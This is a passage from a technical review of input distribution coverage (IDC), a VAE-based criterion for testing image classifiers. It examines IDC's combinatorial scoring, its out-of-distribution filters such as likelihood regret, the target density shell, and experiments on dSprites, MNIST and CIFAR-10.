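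A drawback of the method is that the denominator can depend heavily on which VAE is used. In the Fashion-MNIST rows, two VAEs with 16 latent dimensions each, trained on the same pictures, had 4 and 15 usable dimensions. Their denominators differ by a factor of more than 100, so the same tests are measured against very different lists of combinations.

### A worked example with four images

Dola and colleagues illustrate the procedure with four test images for a network trained on dSprites. One image is entirely black, and the OOD filter removes it. The VAE has ten latent dimensions, five of which are noise. Each of the five usable dimensions has four intervals. With $t = 1$, a combination is one interval in one dimension, so there are 5 × 4 = 20 combinations.

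Each of the three remaining images lands in one interval per dimension, so together they could cover at most 15 of the 20 intervals. They cover 11 because some images share an interval. The score is 11/20, or 55%.

Nine intervals are still empty, two in each of four dimensions and one in the fifth, so two more images are enough to fill them. For each image, the tester picks an empty interval in every dimension where one remains and draws a random value from it. In the fifth dimension, one of the two images can use any interval. The tester then adds random values for the five noise dimensions, and the decoder turns the resulting vector into an image. The two images bring the suite to 100% 1-way coverage if the encoder maps them back to the intervals they came from, which a VAE does only approximately.

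Full 1-way coverage is a weak requirement, as the denominators for larger $t$ show. There are 10 ways to choose two of the five dimensions and 16 ways to combine their intervals, for a total of 160 pairs. There are also 10 ways to choose three dimensions, each with 64 interval combinations, for a total of 640 triples. The target density shell excludes none of them.

| $t$ | Sets of dimensions | Combinations per set | Total | Covered by the three images | Score |
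|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 160 | 24 to 29 | 15% to 18% |
| 3 | 10 | 64 | 640 | 26 to 30 | 4.1% to 4.7% |

The published example gives only the 1-way score, but it is enough to work out the ranges for pairs and triples. Each image contains 10 pairs, so three images contain 30, minus any duplicates. In four of the dimensions, exactly two of the three images share an interval. If the same two images share every time, six pairs are duplicates. If the sharing is spread as evenly as possible among the images, only one pair is a duplicate. The same reasoning gives between zero and four duplicate triples.

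The five-image suite that scores 100% for $t = 1$ covers less than a third of the pairs. A suite needs at least 16 images to cover all pairs and at least 64 to cover all triples, because each image contains at most one combination from any given set of dimensions.

### Generating a whole suite from the gaps

The 2023 framework only measures coverage and leaves the systematic filling of gaps to later work. In *CIT4DNN*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) built a generator that starts from the list of combinations. It produces a table with one column per latent dimension and one row per test, in which every t-way combination appears in at least one row. It then draws a point from the intervals in each row and decodes it.

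With 20 intervals per latent dimension, full 2-way coverage took between 528 and 832 tests, depending on the dataset. The theoretical minimum is 400. Full 3-way coverage took 14,658 tests for MNIST, whose VAE had nine usable dimensions, and 29,702 for SVHN, whose VAE had 30. The minimum for both is 8,000. Random sampling would need about 107,000 tests to reduce the expected number of missing MNIST triples to one, even if every latent value followed the prior exactly.

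The table of rows depends only on the number of dimensions, the intervals, $t$ and the target density, so a tester can reuse it for any dataset whose VAE has the same number of dimensions. Because every dimension has the same intervals, swapping the columns gives a new suite with the same coverage with almost no extra computation.

A decoded image comes without a label, so even with full coverage the tester doesn't know which of the network's answers are wrong. CIT4DNN therefore runs two networks on each image and counts a fault when they disagree, which misses any mistake that both networks make. In 2020, Byun and Rayadurgam had already tried a conditional VAE, which takes the desired label as an additional input. They generated 300,256 random digits with it to find 1,000 that a network classified differently from the intended label. They inspected these by hand and judged 663 to be valid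 failures. The others were either confusing to people or had the wrong label.

### Why triples and 20 intervals

Dola and colleagues used $t = 3$ and 20 intervals in most of their 2023 experiments. Some evidence from ordinary software favours a small $t$. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker cite a series of studies in which one or two parameters caused most failures, and three or more caused progressively fewer. This may not carry over to latent dimensions. Programmers write code that refers to particular parameters, but the network under test doesn't take the VAE's dimensions as input, and a single visible feature may be spread across several of them.

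Dola and colleagues wanted to see whether newly generated tests would raise the coverage score of a dataset's own test images, so they needed settings that left many combinations uncovered by those images. In trial runs, 2-way coverage reached its maximum too soon. They then tried between 5 and 25 intervals with $t = 3$, and chose 20 because it kept the test images' coverage at or below 80% for every VAE and dataset.

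A short calculation shows why these settings work. If the latent values follow the prior exactly, a random test falls into any given t-way combination with probability $1/|P|^t$. The share of combinations that $n$ random tests can be expected to cover is then

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{|P|^t}\right)^n$$

MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have 10,000 test images, which gives the following values.

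| Intervals | Expected 2-way coverage | Expected 3-way coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 15 | over 99.99% | 95% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 71% |
| 25 | over 99.99% | 47% |

With $t = 4$ and 20 intervals, the same number of tests would cover only about 6%. Real scores are somewhat lower than the formula predicts. The MNIST test images, for example, reached 59% 3-way coverage with the six-dimensional VAE, compared with a predicted 71%, probably because the latent values of real digits do not follow the prior exactly.

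The formula depends on the number of tests but not on the number of dimensions. In the ideal case, 1,000 random images would score about 12% and 20,000 would score about 92%, whether the VAE had six dimensions or 63. One therefore cannot tell whether a score of 70% reflects good or bad testing without knowing how many tests produced it. This makes it hard to use a fixed IDC target to decide when to stop testing, although IDC can still compare test suites of equal size.

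The 2024 work on CIT4DNN offers some support for preferring a larger $t$ to more intervals. Its test suites became more diverse when either setting increased, and $t$ had the greater effect. It measured diversity by counting the combinations of three human-defined features (slant, brightness and stroke complexity) that appeared in the generated MNIST digits. But the suites also grew, so at least part of the added diversity may come from having more images. Going from $t = 1$ to $t = 3$ with 20 intervals raises the minimum number of tests from 20 to 8,000, while going from 4 to 20 intervals with $t = 3$ raises it from 64 to 8,000.

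## How are inputs outside the training distribution kept out of the count?

IDC needs a filter because its encoder returns a latent vector for any input, even random noise, and nothing in the vector shows that it is meaningless. Reconstruction error is not a reliable filter, because a VAE can reconstruct unfamiliar images well. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) found that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles reconstructs pictures of house numbers very well.

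IDC therefore has a separate out-of-distribution filter in front of the encoder. Dola and colleagues used it in only two of their six experiments, a study of running time and a comparison with white-box criteria. In the other four, they mostly used the datasets' own images, which they assumed to be in-distribution.

### Why a low probability is not enough

The simplest filter, rejecting images to which the VAE assigns a low probability, fails on some datasets because a VAE can assign a higher probability to images from outside its training distribution than to images from inside it. Xiao and colleagues measured this in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more probable image. Their CIFAR-10 VAE averaged 4.12 on CIFAR-10's own test images, 3.63 on house numbers, 2.49 on single-colour squares and 5.98 on random noise. A probability cut-off would reject the noise, but one strict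 enough to reject the single-colour squares would also reject many CIFAR-10 test images.

In 2021, Dola and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing MNIST and SVHN, since earlier work had not found it in models trained on those two datasets. Their 2023 study included CIFAR-10, so they needed a different score and chose likelihood regret, which Xiao and colleagues had proposed.

### Likelihood regret

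Likelihood regret measures how much better a VAE could represent an image if its encoder were adjusted to that image alone.

1. Estimate the log-likelihood of the image with the trained VAE.
2. Train a copy of the encoder further on this one image, keeping the decoder fixed. Xiao and colleagues used 100 training steps.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again with the adjusted encoder.
4. Subtract the first estimate from the second.

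In symbols, the regret of an image $x$ is

$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x;\, \theta, \phi_x) - \mathcal{L}(x;\, \theta, \phi)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the estimated log-likelihood, $\theta$ is the decoder, $\phi$ is the original encoder and $\phi_x$ is the encoder after the extra training. For an image like the training data, the original encoder is already close to the best one, so the regret is small. For a foreign image, there is usually more room for improvement.

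The decoder has to stay fixed because a VAE can fit almost any single image when both of its networks are adjusted, so the regret becomes large for familiar images too. When Xiao and colleagues adjusted both networks, the method could no longer separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

They compared several scores using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen foreign image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means that foreign images almost always get less suspicious scores than familiar ones. The table gives the results for VAEs trained on CIFAR-10.

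| Foreign images | Likelihood | Likelihood regret | Input complexity (PNG) | Latent distance and reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.008 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.027 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.912 | 0.279 |
| CelebA faces | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.576 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.624 | 0.527 |
| Random noise | 1 | 0.994 | 0.032 | 0.983 |
| Single colour | 0.258 | 0.974 | 1 | 0.431 |

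Likelihood regret is the only score in the table that stays above 0.5 in every row, but it still makes many mistakes. Its AUROC of 0.875 on house numbers means that in one of every eight pairs, the house number scores as more normal than the CIFAR-10 image. For faces, this happens in more than one pair in four. Xiao and colleagues attribute the weak results on faces and scenes to the texture of those images, which resembles that of CIFAR-10 photographs.

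Plain likelihood can also work better than likelihood regret. With a VAE trained on house numbers and CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution set, plain likelihood scored 0.982, compared with 0.924 for likelihood regret.

### Setting the threshold on foreign datasets

To turn the regret into a yes-or-no decision, a tester needs a cut-off. Dola and colleagues collected images that were clearly foreign, computed their regret along with that of ordinary test images, and tried a range of cut-offs. They kept the one with the highest F-score:

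$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Here precision is the share of accepted images that really are in-distribution, and recall is the share of in-distribution images that the filter accepts.

The procedure for MNIST used 1,000 images from each of seven other sources: clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs, house numbers, Japanese characters, letters in unusual typefaces, noise and single-colour squares. A similar procedure for dSprites gave a cut-off of 40.3, and the filter rejects any image with a regret above that value.

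The weakness of this procedure is that the foreign images are much easier to recognise than the tests the filter must classify. A test generator usually starts from a real digit and alters it, so its output looks far more like a digit than a shirt does. The 2021 detector, whose cut-off came from a single foreign dataset for each task, wrongly accepted only 1.42% of clothing images as digits and 6.19% of CIFAR-10 images as house numbers. But it rejected more than half of the readable digits that DLFuzz produced.

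Riccio and Tonella compared this detector with SelfOracle, which sets its cut-off without any foreign images. SelfOracle fits a statistical curve to the VAE's reconstruction errors on the training data, and the tester chooses what share of ordinary images it may reject. When they set this share at 0.01%, SelfOracle accepted every readable DLFuzz digit.

A more permissive cut-off has its own drawback. The two detectors made opposite mistakes on the DeepXplore house-number images on which both human assessors agreed.

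| Detector | Valid images wrongly rejected | Invalid images wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 detector | 31 of 52 | 6 of 16 |
| SelfOracle | 1 of 52 | 16 of 16 |

SelfOracle detected none of the invalid images in this group. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cut-off, because the two detectors also use different decoders and training objectives.

When the training data are varied photographs, it can be hard to find a suitable out-of-distribution set. For ImageNet, Riccio and Tonella followed the advice in the 2021 study and chose pictures of celebrities' faces. The VAE reconstructed many of the faces well because they share low-level features with ImageNet photographs. The scores of the two sets overlapped so much that no cut-off separated them properly.

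Both detectors rely on reconstruction, so their error rates do not apply directly to likelihood regret. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Dola and colleagues compared likelihood regret with human judgments of validity.

### The cost of filtering and two cheaper filters

Likelihood regret is slow because it retrains an encoder for every test. For 10,000 tests, filtering took 8,216 seconds on MNIST and 10,968 seconds (about three hours) on CIFAR-10. Encoding the tests and counting their combinations took 5 to 60 seconds. The filter accounted for more than 99% of IDC's running time.

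Dola and colleagues also tried two faster filters, input complexity and ODIN. Input complexity corrects the likelihood for the fact that simple images tend to get a high probability whatever they show. It subtracts the length of the losslessly compressed image from the negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{score}(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - \text{compressed length of } x \text{ in bits}$$

A single-colour square compresses to almost nothing, so little is subtracted from its score, which still marks it as out of distribution. Random noise hardly compresses at all, and the large subtraction makes it look normal. This is why input complexity has an AUROC of 0.032 on noise. With other generative models, the gap in likelihood between noise and photographs is often large enough to outweigh the subtraction, but with a VAE the gap is much smaller.

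ODIN uses a classifier's output probabilities instead of a generative model, so it needs labelled training data. It could also bias the choice of tests. If the classifier resembles the network under test, ODIN may remove images that network is unsure about, which could be the ones that reveal faults.

To compare the three filters, Dola and colleagues generated 2,000 CIFAR-10 tests with DeepXplore and DeepTest, which applies changes such as rotation, blur and brightness.

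| Filter | Tests accepted | Seconds per test |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood regret | 1,686 | 1.17 |
| Input complexity | 1,845 | 0.19 |
| ODIN | 1,628 | 0.09 |

With ODIN in place of likelihood regret, the running time for CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images fell from 11,047 to 893 seconds.

Likelihood regret rejected 314 tests and ODIN rejected 372, but the study does not report how many tests both rejected. Despite the similar totals, the two filters could in principle have rejected entirely different images. The study also does not report how many of the 2,000 tests people would consider valid, so it can't show which filter was the most accurate.

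The choice of filter also affects the coverage score by changing how many tests remain. If the accepted tests followed the VAE's prior exactly, 1,628 of them would be expected to cover 18.4% of the 3-way combinations with 20 intervals, and 1,845 would be expected to cover 20.6%. A more permissive filter can therefore raise the score by about two percentage points even if all the extra tests are ordinary.

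### The target density shell

After filtering and encoding, IDC also checks each test's latent vector. It keeps the test only if the vector's distance from the origin lies between an inner and an outer limit. The region between these limits is the target density shell.

The shape follows from the VAE's prior. If each of $k$ latent values follows a standard normal distribution, the squared distance from the origin,

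$$z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_k^2,$$

follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, whose mean is $k$. With 63 dimensions, a typical point is therefore about $\sqrt{63} \approx 7.9$ away from the origin. Although the density is highest at the origin itself, the region around it is so small that almost no points fall there.

The tester chooses how much of the probability the shell should hold. Dola and colleagues suggest 0.95 for a non-critical system and 0.99999 for a critical one, and they used 0.9999 in their experiments. At 0.9999, the shell in their five-dimensional dSprites example has an inner radius of 0.25 and an outer radius of 5.22. It would exclude about one test in 10,000 if the latent values followed the prior.

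IDC leaves the noise dimensions out of the distance. The CIFAR-10 VAE, for example, has only 11 usable dimensions out of 64. If all 64 were included, the inner limit on the squared distance would be about 28. For a real image, the 11 usable dimensions would contribute about 11 on average, and the 53 noise dimensions almost nothing. The shell would then exclude nearly every real image for being too close to the origin.

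The shell is a poor substitute for the OOD filter, because an image from outside the training distribution can have an ordinary latent vector. The score in the last column of the AUROC table combines reconstruction error with a distance in the latent space. With the CIFAR-10 VAE, it ranked digits and house numbers as more normal than CIFAR-10's own images. It did better with a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, with an AUROC of 0.877 for MNIST digits.

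### Does the shell exclude any combinations?

The shell also removes infeasible combinations from IDC's denominator. A t-way combination is feasible if at least one point in the shell falls in its intervals, whatever that point's values in the other dimensions.

IDC counts the feasible combinations by building them one interval at a time. At each step, a constraint solver checks whether the intervals chosen so far still allow a point inside the shell. If they do not, the search abandons that branch. The solver works with squared coordinates, which turns the distance into a simple sum.

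Because the prior is symmetric, the search can skip most cases. Every dimension has the same intervals, so the search examines only one set of $t$ dimensions and multiplies the result by the number of such sets. The order of the intervals doesn't matter either, which reduces the number of cases from 8,000 to at most 1,540 when there are 20 intervals and $t = 3$. In the 2023 study, the search took between 0.85 and 1.53 seconds.

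At the published settings, however, the search has nothing to find. The combination most likely to lie outside the shell is one that places all three dimensions in an outermost interval, which begins 1.645 away from zero. The point of the combination nearest to the origin has zero in every other dimension, so its squared distance is

$$3 \times 1.645^2 \approx 8.1$$

The outer limit is lowest for the VAEs with four usable dimensions, the fewest of any. Even for these, a shell that holds 0.9999 of the probability must extend to a squared distance of at least 23.5, so the combination is well within the outer limit.

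The inner limit excludes no combinations either. With four or more usable dimensions, a 3-way combination always leaves at least one dimension free, and a large enough value in that dimension moves the point far enough out to meet the limit. All 8,000 combinations in each set of three dimensions are feasible, so the denominator is the total number of combinations.

Lowering the target density to 0.95 would not change this, because the outer limit for four dimensions would still be at least 9.5. At a target density of 0.9999, a tester would need at least roughly 400 intervals per dimension before the shell excluded any 3-way combination.

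The shell would matter more for a criterion that requires full combinations. In a 63-dimensional space, the cell that takes the outermost interval in every dimension starts at a squared distance of about 170, while the outer limit is below 120. Byun and Rayadurgam's criterion would count such a cell as permanently uncovered. IDC avoids the problem mainly by counting triples.

### The filter is separate from the feature space

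Dola and colleagues say that one advantage of IDC over white-box criteria is that it discounts unrealistic inputs. But that advantage comes almost entirely from the OOD filter, which runs before IDC encodes anything. A tester can compute neuron coverage on the filtered tests just as easily.

In 2021, Dola and colleagues modified DeepXplore to update neuron coverage only when a new test passed the VAE's validity check. In 2023, they used likelihood regret to filter tests from three generators, then compared IDC with six white-box criteria on the tests that remained. Filtering makes the comparison fairer, but it also prevents the experiment from showing whether IDC resists invalid inputs better than the other criteria.

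Without the filter, IDC would also count invalid images towards coverage, such as a shoe encoded among the digits. Dola and colleagues criticise Byun and Rayadurgam's earlier criterion because it counts such inputs.

The latent space may still provide some protection by itself. Unlike neuron boundary coverage, IDC has no intervals that only values outside the training range can cover. Its outermost intervals have no outer edge, so an extreme value adds no more coverage than a moderately high one, and the shell removes the most extreme vectors. But real images may leave many combinations of outer intervals empty, and a strange image could fill them.

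None of the studies discussed so far scores both IDC and neuron coverage on the same valid and invalid tests without a filter, so it is unknown whether the latent space itself helps keep invalid inputs out of the count. To find out, researchers would need to compute both criteria on equal numbers of valid and invalid tests, with and without the same filter.

### Readable images that a filter rejects

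In the 2023 comparison, the filter rejected the vast majority of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images that DeepTest had brightened. Dola and colleagues left these tests out of their plots. They kept the brightened CIFAR-10 images, which the filter accepted as in-distribution.

A moderately brightened digit loses its black background but is still easy to read, while strong brightening can make it unreadable. Riccio and Tonella found that DeepXplore's lighting changes turned some digits almost completely white or black. The 2023 study does not report how many of the rejected images people could read, so some of the rejections may have been correct.

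Detectors can also reject valid inputs because their style is unfamiliar. DeepJanus, a generator that redraws digits from their outlines, produced black-and-white versions of house numbers. Riccio and Tonella's assessors agreed that 46 of these were valid, but both detectors rejected all 46.

Whether a tester should exclude such images depends on how people will use the network. If a camera will sometimes overexpose its pictures, the network has to handle bright images, and excluding them with a filter based on the training data hides a gap in the testing. In 2021, Dola and colleagues sketched a design in which this exclusion would be more justified. The finished system would contain the same OOD detector and return an error for any input it rejects. Testers could then limit the network's tests to accepted inputs, but they would have to test the detector separately on a wider range. Likelihood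 regret may be too slow to serve as the detector in a system that has to respond quickly.

Researchers have proposed better validity checks. Riccio and Tonella suggest training detectors on images with faint added noise, so that a slightly grey background doesn't affect the result, and using human judgments of what an image means. Ghobari and colleagues combined several image measures with active learning, in which people label selected examples to train the validator. Their method significantly outperformed validators that used only a VAE's reconstruction error or only visual fidelity.

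Guo and colleagues also report the use of an automated check that measures how semantically similar an altered image is to its original. It could accept a brightened digit, but it doesn't work for images that a generative model creates from scratch, because they have no original.

### Restricting what the generator produces

Instead of filtering out invalid images afterwards, a tester can restrict a generative model to the more typical part of its latent space. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, examined whether this makes the tests less diverse. They used StyleGAN2, an image generator that has a latent space but no encoder like a VAE's. Their method moves each latent vector $w$ towards the average vector $\bar{w}$:

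$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

Setting $\psi = 1$ leaves every vector unchanged, while $\psi = 0.5$ moves each one halfway to the average. They also tried an adaptive version, which lowers $\psi$ step by step for each starting vector until its image passes a set of automatic checks.

For each setting, the researchers collected 25 images near the point where a classifier changes its answer. Two people judged whether each image was a valid example of its class. The researchers then measured diversity as the average perceptual difference between the valid images. Each table cell gives the share of valid images, followed by their diversity.

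| Dataset | No restriction | $\psi = 0.8$ | $\psi = 0.6$ | $\psi = 0.5$ | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 44%, 0.194 | 64%, 0.215 | 80%, 0.152 | 68%, 0.143 | 60%, 0.252 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92%, 0.240 | 100%, 0.173 | 96%, 0.166 | 100%, 0.170 | 88%, 0.214 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52%, 0.424 | 64%, 0.400 | 68%, 0.383 | 64%, 0.338 | 52%, 0.421 |

With strong restriction ($\psi = 0.6$ and $\psi = 0.5$), more images were valid than without restriction on all three datasets, but the valid images were less diverse. On MNIST, however, both $\psi = 0.8$ and the adaptive version improved validity and diversity.

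The adaptive result is weak evidence, however. On MNIST, the improvement was from 11 valid images to 15. On Fashion-MNIST, the adaptive version did worse than no restriction on both measures, and on CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference.

IDC's shell is a much milder restriction. At a target density of 0.9999, it keeps nearly everything the prior would produce, so it is unlikely to improve validity or reduce diversity by much. Lowering the target density might create a similar trade-off between validity and diversity, but the StyleGAN2 results may not apply directly because Merabishvili and colleagues move vectors towards the centre of the latent space, while IDC's shell also excludes points too close to the centre.

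## Does the score register which features a test suite contains?

After a filter removes out-of-distribution images, a coverage score should depend on which features the remaining images contain. A suite with small, medium and large shapes should score higher than one with only small shapes, even if the second suite has more images. In 2023, Dola and colleagues checked whether IDC does this, using images with known features, tests from several generators, and test sets split by feature.

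### New feature values in dSprites

dSprites is suited to this check because its makers recorded the features of every image. It has one image for each combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, or 737,280 in total. The researchers set aside a tenth of the images as a test set and trained VAEs on the rest. They used three VAE designs and trained each one ten times, because two training runs never produce quite the same model. All the VAEs had five usable dimensions. With ten intervals per dimension, there were 10,000 3-way combinations to cover.

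For each feature, the experiment started with the test images that had only some of its values, such as the first two of the six sizes. It then compared two ways of enlarging this set, either adding test images with a new value or adding training images with the values already present. The table gives the median coverage for one VAE design.

| Images | Number added | 3-way coverage |
|---|---|---|
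| Two sizes | | 60.64% |
| Two sizes, plus a third size | 12,278 | 70.93% |
| Two sizes, plus more images of the same two | 221,212 | 63.16% |

Adding images with a new, third size raised coverage by 10.3 percentage points, while adding a much larger set with familiar sizes raised it by 2.5. Per image, the new size added more than 70 times as much coverage.

In 585 of 750 comparisons (78%) across all features and VAEs, adding images with new feature values raised coverage more than adding images with values already in the suite. Dola and colleagues describe the second addition as about nine times as large as the first, but for the size feature that is the minimum. The training set has about nine images for every test image of a given size, so the ratio is about 9 when the suite starts with one size, 18 when it starts with two, and 45 when it starts with five.

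For shape, size and both positions, a test for paired measurements gave p-values below 0.00000001. These p-values somewhat overstate the certainty, because the 750 comparisons reuse the same images and the same 30 VAEs. But the effect in the size example is large enough to be convincing without them.

The design favoured new values because the suite with two sizes was already large. It had over 24,000 images, each containing ten 3-way combinations, so more images of the same sizes could add few new combinations. They would have raised coverage much more in a suite of a few hundred images. The experiment therefore shows that IDC levels off once a suite has few new combinations of its feature values left to add, which is a useful property, but it does not show that the score is independent of suite size.

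Dola and colleagues also conclude that IDC effectively measures interactions between features. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it only adds new values of a single feature. A much simpler score that measured each latent dimension separately might have passed the same test. A test for interactions would keep every shape and every position in the suite but remove one combination, such as hearts on the left, and check whether the 3-way score fell.

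### Why orientation failed

Orientation was the exception, with a p-value of 0.99. Images with new orientations generally raised coverage less than the larger number of images with familiar orientations did.

Dola and colleagues suspect that symmetry is the cause. A square looks the same after a turn of 90 degrees, an ellipse after 180 and a heart only after 360. The 40 orientations and three shapes in dSprites make 120 shape-orientation pairs, but only about 70 of them look different: 10 for the square, 20 for the ellipse and 40 for the heart. Once a suite covers the first quarter turn, further orientations add no new squares, and after the half turn they add no new ellipses. If symmetry is the whole explanation, it was correct for new orientations to raise IDC less than new sizes or positions did, because about 50 of the 120 pairs differ from earlier ones only in their labels.

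Another possibility is that VAEs encode orientation badly, in which case IDC would also overlook real differences between hearts. Two papers make this plausible. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same symmetries and identifies orientation as the hardest dSprites feature to encode. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026) also found that its learned representation recovered orientation worst. It points out that orientation runs in a circle whose length depends on the shape, and that an ordinary latent space cannot represent this structure. It did not test whether this caused the poor recovery.

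*DSReg* (2026) limits orientation to a quarter-turn range in its dSprites experiments, so that no two orientations of a shape give the same image. Repeating the IDC experiment with this limit would help distinguish between the two explanations. If new orientations still did not raise the score, the encoder would be the more likely cause.

### New tests from several generators

Most datasets have no record of their features, so Dola and colleagues next looked at whether the score rises when a tester adds tests of a new kind. They started with the 10,000 test images of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 and added 1,000 tests from DeepXplore. They then added seven batches of 1,000 DeepTest images, one for each type of change, in this order: shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, contrast, brightness and blur. The last 1,000 tests came from DLFuzz. Without the brightened MNIST and Fashion-MNIST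 images, most of which the filter had rejected, there were 25 steps across the three datasets.

At each step, they compared the rise in IDC with the rise in six white-box criteria. Four of these were neuron coverage, 100-multisection coverage, boundary coverage and strong activation coverage. The other two were versions of surprise coverage, which takes a range of distances from the training data and measures how much of it the tests' neuron activations cover. One version uses estimated likelihood and the other uses distance directly. The table gives the p-values for testing whether IDC rose more.

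| Criterion compared with IDC | p-value |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0.00000003 |
| 100-multisection | 0.00000015 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 0.005 |
| Boundary | 0.018 |
| Strong activation | 0.070 |
| Distance-based surprise | 0.552 |

IDC rose more than neuron coverage at every step. It was also significantly more responsive than multisection, boundary and likelihood-based surprise coverage at the 0.05 level. The result for boundary coverage would no longer be significant after a standard correction for six comparisons.

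IDC was not significantly more responsive than the remaining two criteria. In a thesis from the same year, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, Dola (2023) calls IDC more sensitive to feature diversity than the baseline criteria, a broader claim than these results support. Distance-based surprise coverage rose more than IDC at 11 of the 25 steps, including seven of the nine on CIFAR-10, the only one of the three datasets made up of colour photographs.

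Dola and colleagues also counted how often each criterion rose by less than 1%. This happened at 5 of the 25 steps for IDC, 8 for distance-based surprise coverage and 19 for strong activation coverage. The occasional rises in strong activation coverage were large, so the statistical test did not show it to be clearly worse. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, it rose more than IDC when the researchers added images with altered contrast.

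Some of the settings worked against IDC and others in its favour. For each dataset, the researchers used the VAE that had made IDC least responsive in an earlier experiment. But they chose 20 intervals per dimension so that IDC would have room to rise here. They ran the white-box criteria at fixed settings, such as a threshold of 0.25 for neuron coverage, and a criterion whose score is already near 100% can't rise much, whatever the new tests contain. The OOD filter further disadvantaged boundary and strong activation coverage, because it removed many of the tests most likely to push neurons into their corner-case regions.

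### Is it good for a score to rise?

Dola and colleagues justify the comparison by saying that an effective measure should rise noticeably when a tester adds new inputs. This is a poor standard on its own, because a simple count of the different images in a suite would rise every time without measuring anything about their features.

It also conflicts with the reasoning behind the dSprites experiment, where IDC did well because it hardly changed when the researchers added 221,212 images of familiar sizes. In the generator experiment, a change in the score was the good result. Both results can count in IDC's favour only if the generated tests contained something new, which the study did not measure independently. Some of them plausibly did, since shifting a digit to the side puts it in a position that MNIST's centred digits don't have. This is less obvious for DLFuzz, which keeps each image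 close to the original.

The 1% threshold is also too easy for IDC to reach. If latent values followed the prior exactly, adding 1,000 ordinary images to a suite of 10,000 would raise 3-way coverage by about 3.4 percentage points, and adding 1,000 to a suite of 18,000 would still raise it by 1.2 points. So IDC could have passed the threshold at every step with more images of the same kind. These are rough estimates, but because of this possibility the experiment needed a control group of 1,000 new, unaltered images at each step.

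Kim and colleagues say in their 2026 review that a coverage score must never fall when tests are added to a suite, since new tests can't undo what earlier ones have covered, but it may stay the same if the new tests are redundant. They also warn against equating coverage with diversity, because whether one suite is more diverse than another depends on the point of view. Two images can be nearly identical to a person and very different to a network, or the reverse. Using one clustering method, they found that 40 well-chosen CIFAR-10 images could represent the diversity of the whole test set.

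Kim and colleagues recommend measuring sensitivity on a series of suites, each containing the previous one and known to be stronger, preferably because it detects more real or artificial faults. The 2023 suites are nested, but Dola and colleagues did not check in this experiment whether each one found more faults than the last. The results therefore show that IDC responds to many kinds of generated tests, but not that it responds to the tests that make a suite stronger.

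### Mutation score on test sets split by feature

The third experiment compares IDC with the mutation score. Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) built *DeepCrime*, a tool that alters networks by imitating developers' mistakes, such as mislabelling training images, deleting some of them or stopping training too early. Because training is partly random, the tool trains the original network and each altered version 20 times. A test set detects an alteration if the difference in accuracy on that set between the two groups of networks is statistically significant and large enough.

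The mutation score is the share of alterations detectable with the training data that the test set also detects. In one of their examples, the training data reveal any deletion of more than 5% of the training images, while the test set reveals only deletions of more than 25%. The test set's score for this type of mistake is then

$$\frac{99 - 25}{99 - 5} \approx 79\%$$

since the tool deletes at most 99% of the images. The overall score averages over all types of mistake.

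Dola and colleagues split the MNIST test images into digits that slant left and digits that slant right, and checked the result by hand. They split Fashion-MNIST by type of object instead, because the latent dimensions of their models for that dataset didn't correspond to features people could recognise.

| Test set | 3-way coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, left-slanting | 36.34% | 100% |
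| MNIST, right-slanting | 32.81% | 93.33% |
| MNIST, all | 59.34% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, footwear and bags | 25.17% | 91.93% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 36.67% | 80.64% |
| Fashion-MNIST, all | 56.95% | 100% |

On average, the split sets' IDC scores were 42% to 46% lower, in relative terms, than the full set's. Their mutation scores were 3% lower on MNIST and 14% lower on Fashion-MNIST. Dola and colleagues conclude that mutation testing is much less sensitive to feature diversity than IDC is.

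The problem is that each split set is also smaller than the full set, and IDC falls when a suite shrinks, whatever the images show. The study has no comparison with random subsets of the same size, but a short calculation gives an idea of the effect. The full suite misses a combination only if both halves miss it. For random halves, this means that

$$(\text{share missed by a half})^2 \le \text{share missed by the whole}$$

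with equality if all combinations are equally common. The full MNIST set missed 40.7% of the combinations, so a random half would miss at most 63.8% on average and cover at least 36.2%. The two slanted sets covered 34.6% on average. If they were about equal in size, the smaller number of images could account for as much as 23 of the 25 percentage points by which coverage fell.

The evidence from Fashion-MNIST is a little stronger. Its ten categories have 1,000 test images each, so there were 4,000 images of footwear and bags and 6,000 of clothing. By the same reasoning, random sets of these sizes would cover at least 28.6% and 39.7%. Both actual sets scored at least three points lower, so IDC did register the missing objects. The true effect could be larger, since the figures for random sets are only lower limits. Dola and colleagues had measured random subsets of both datasets in a separate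 experiment but did not use them as a baseline here.

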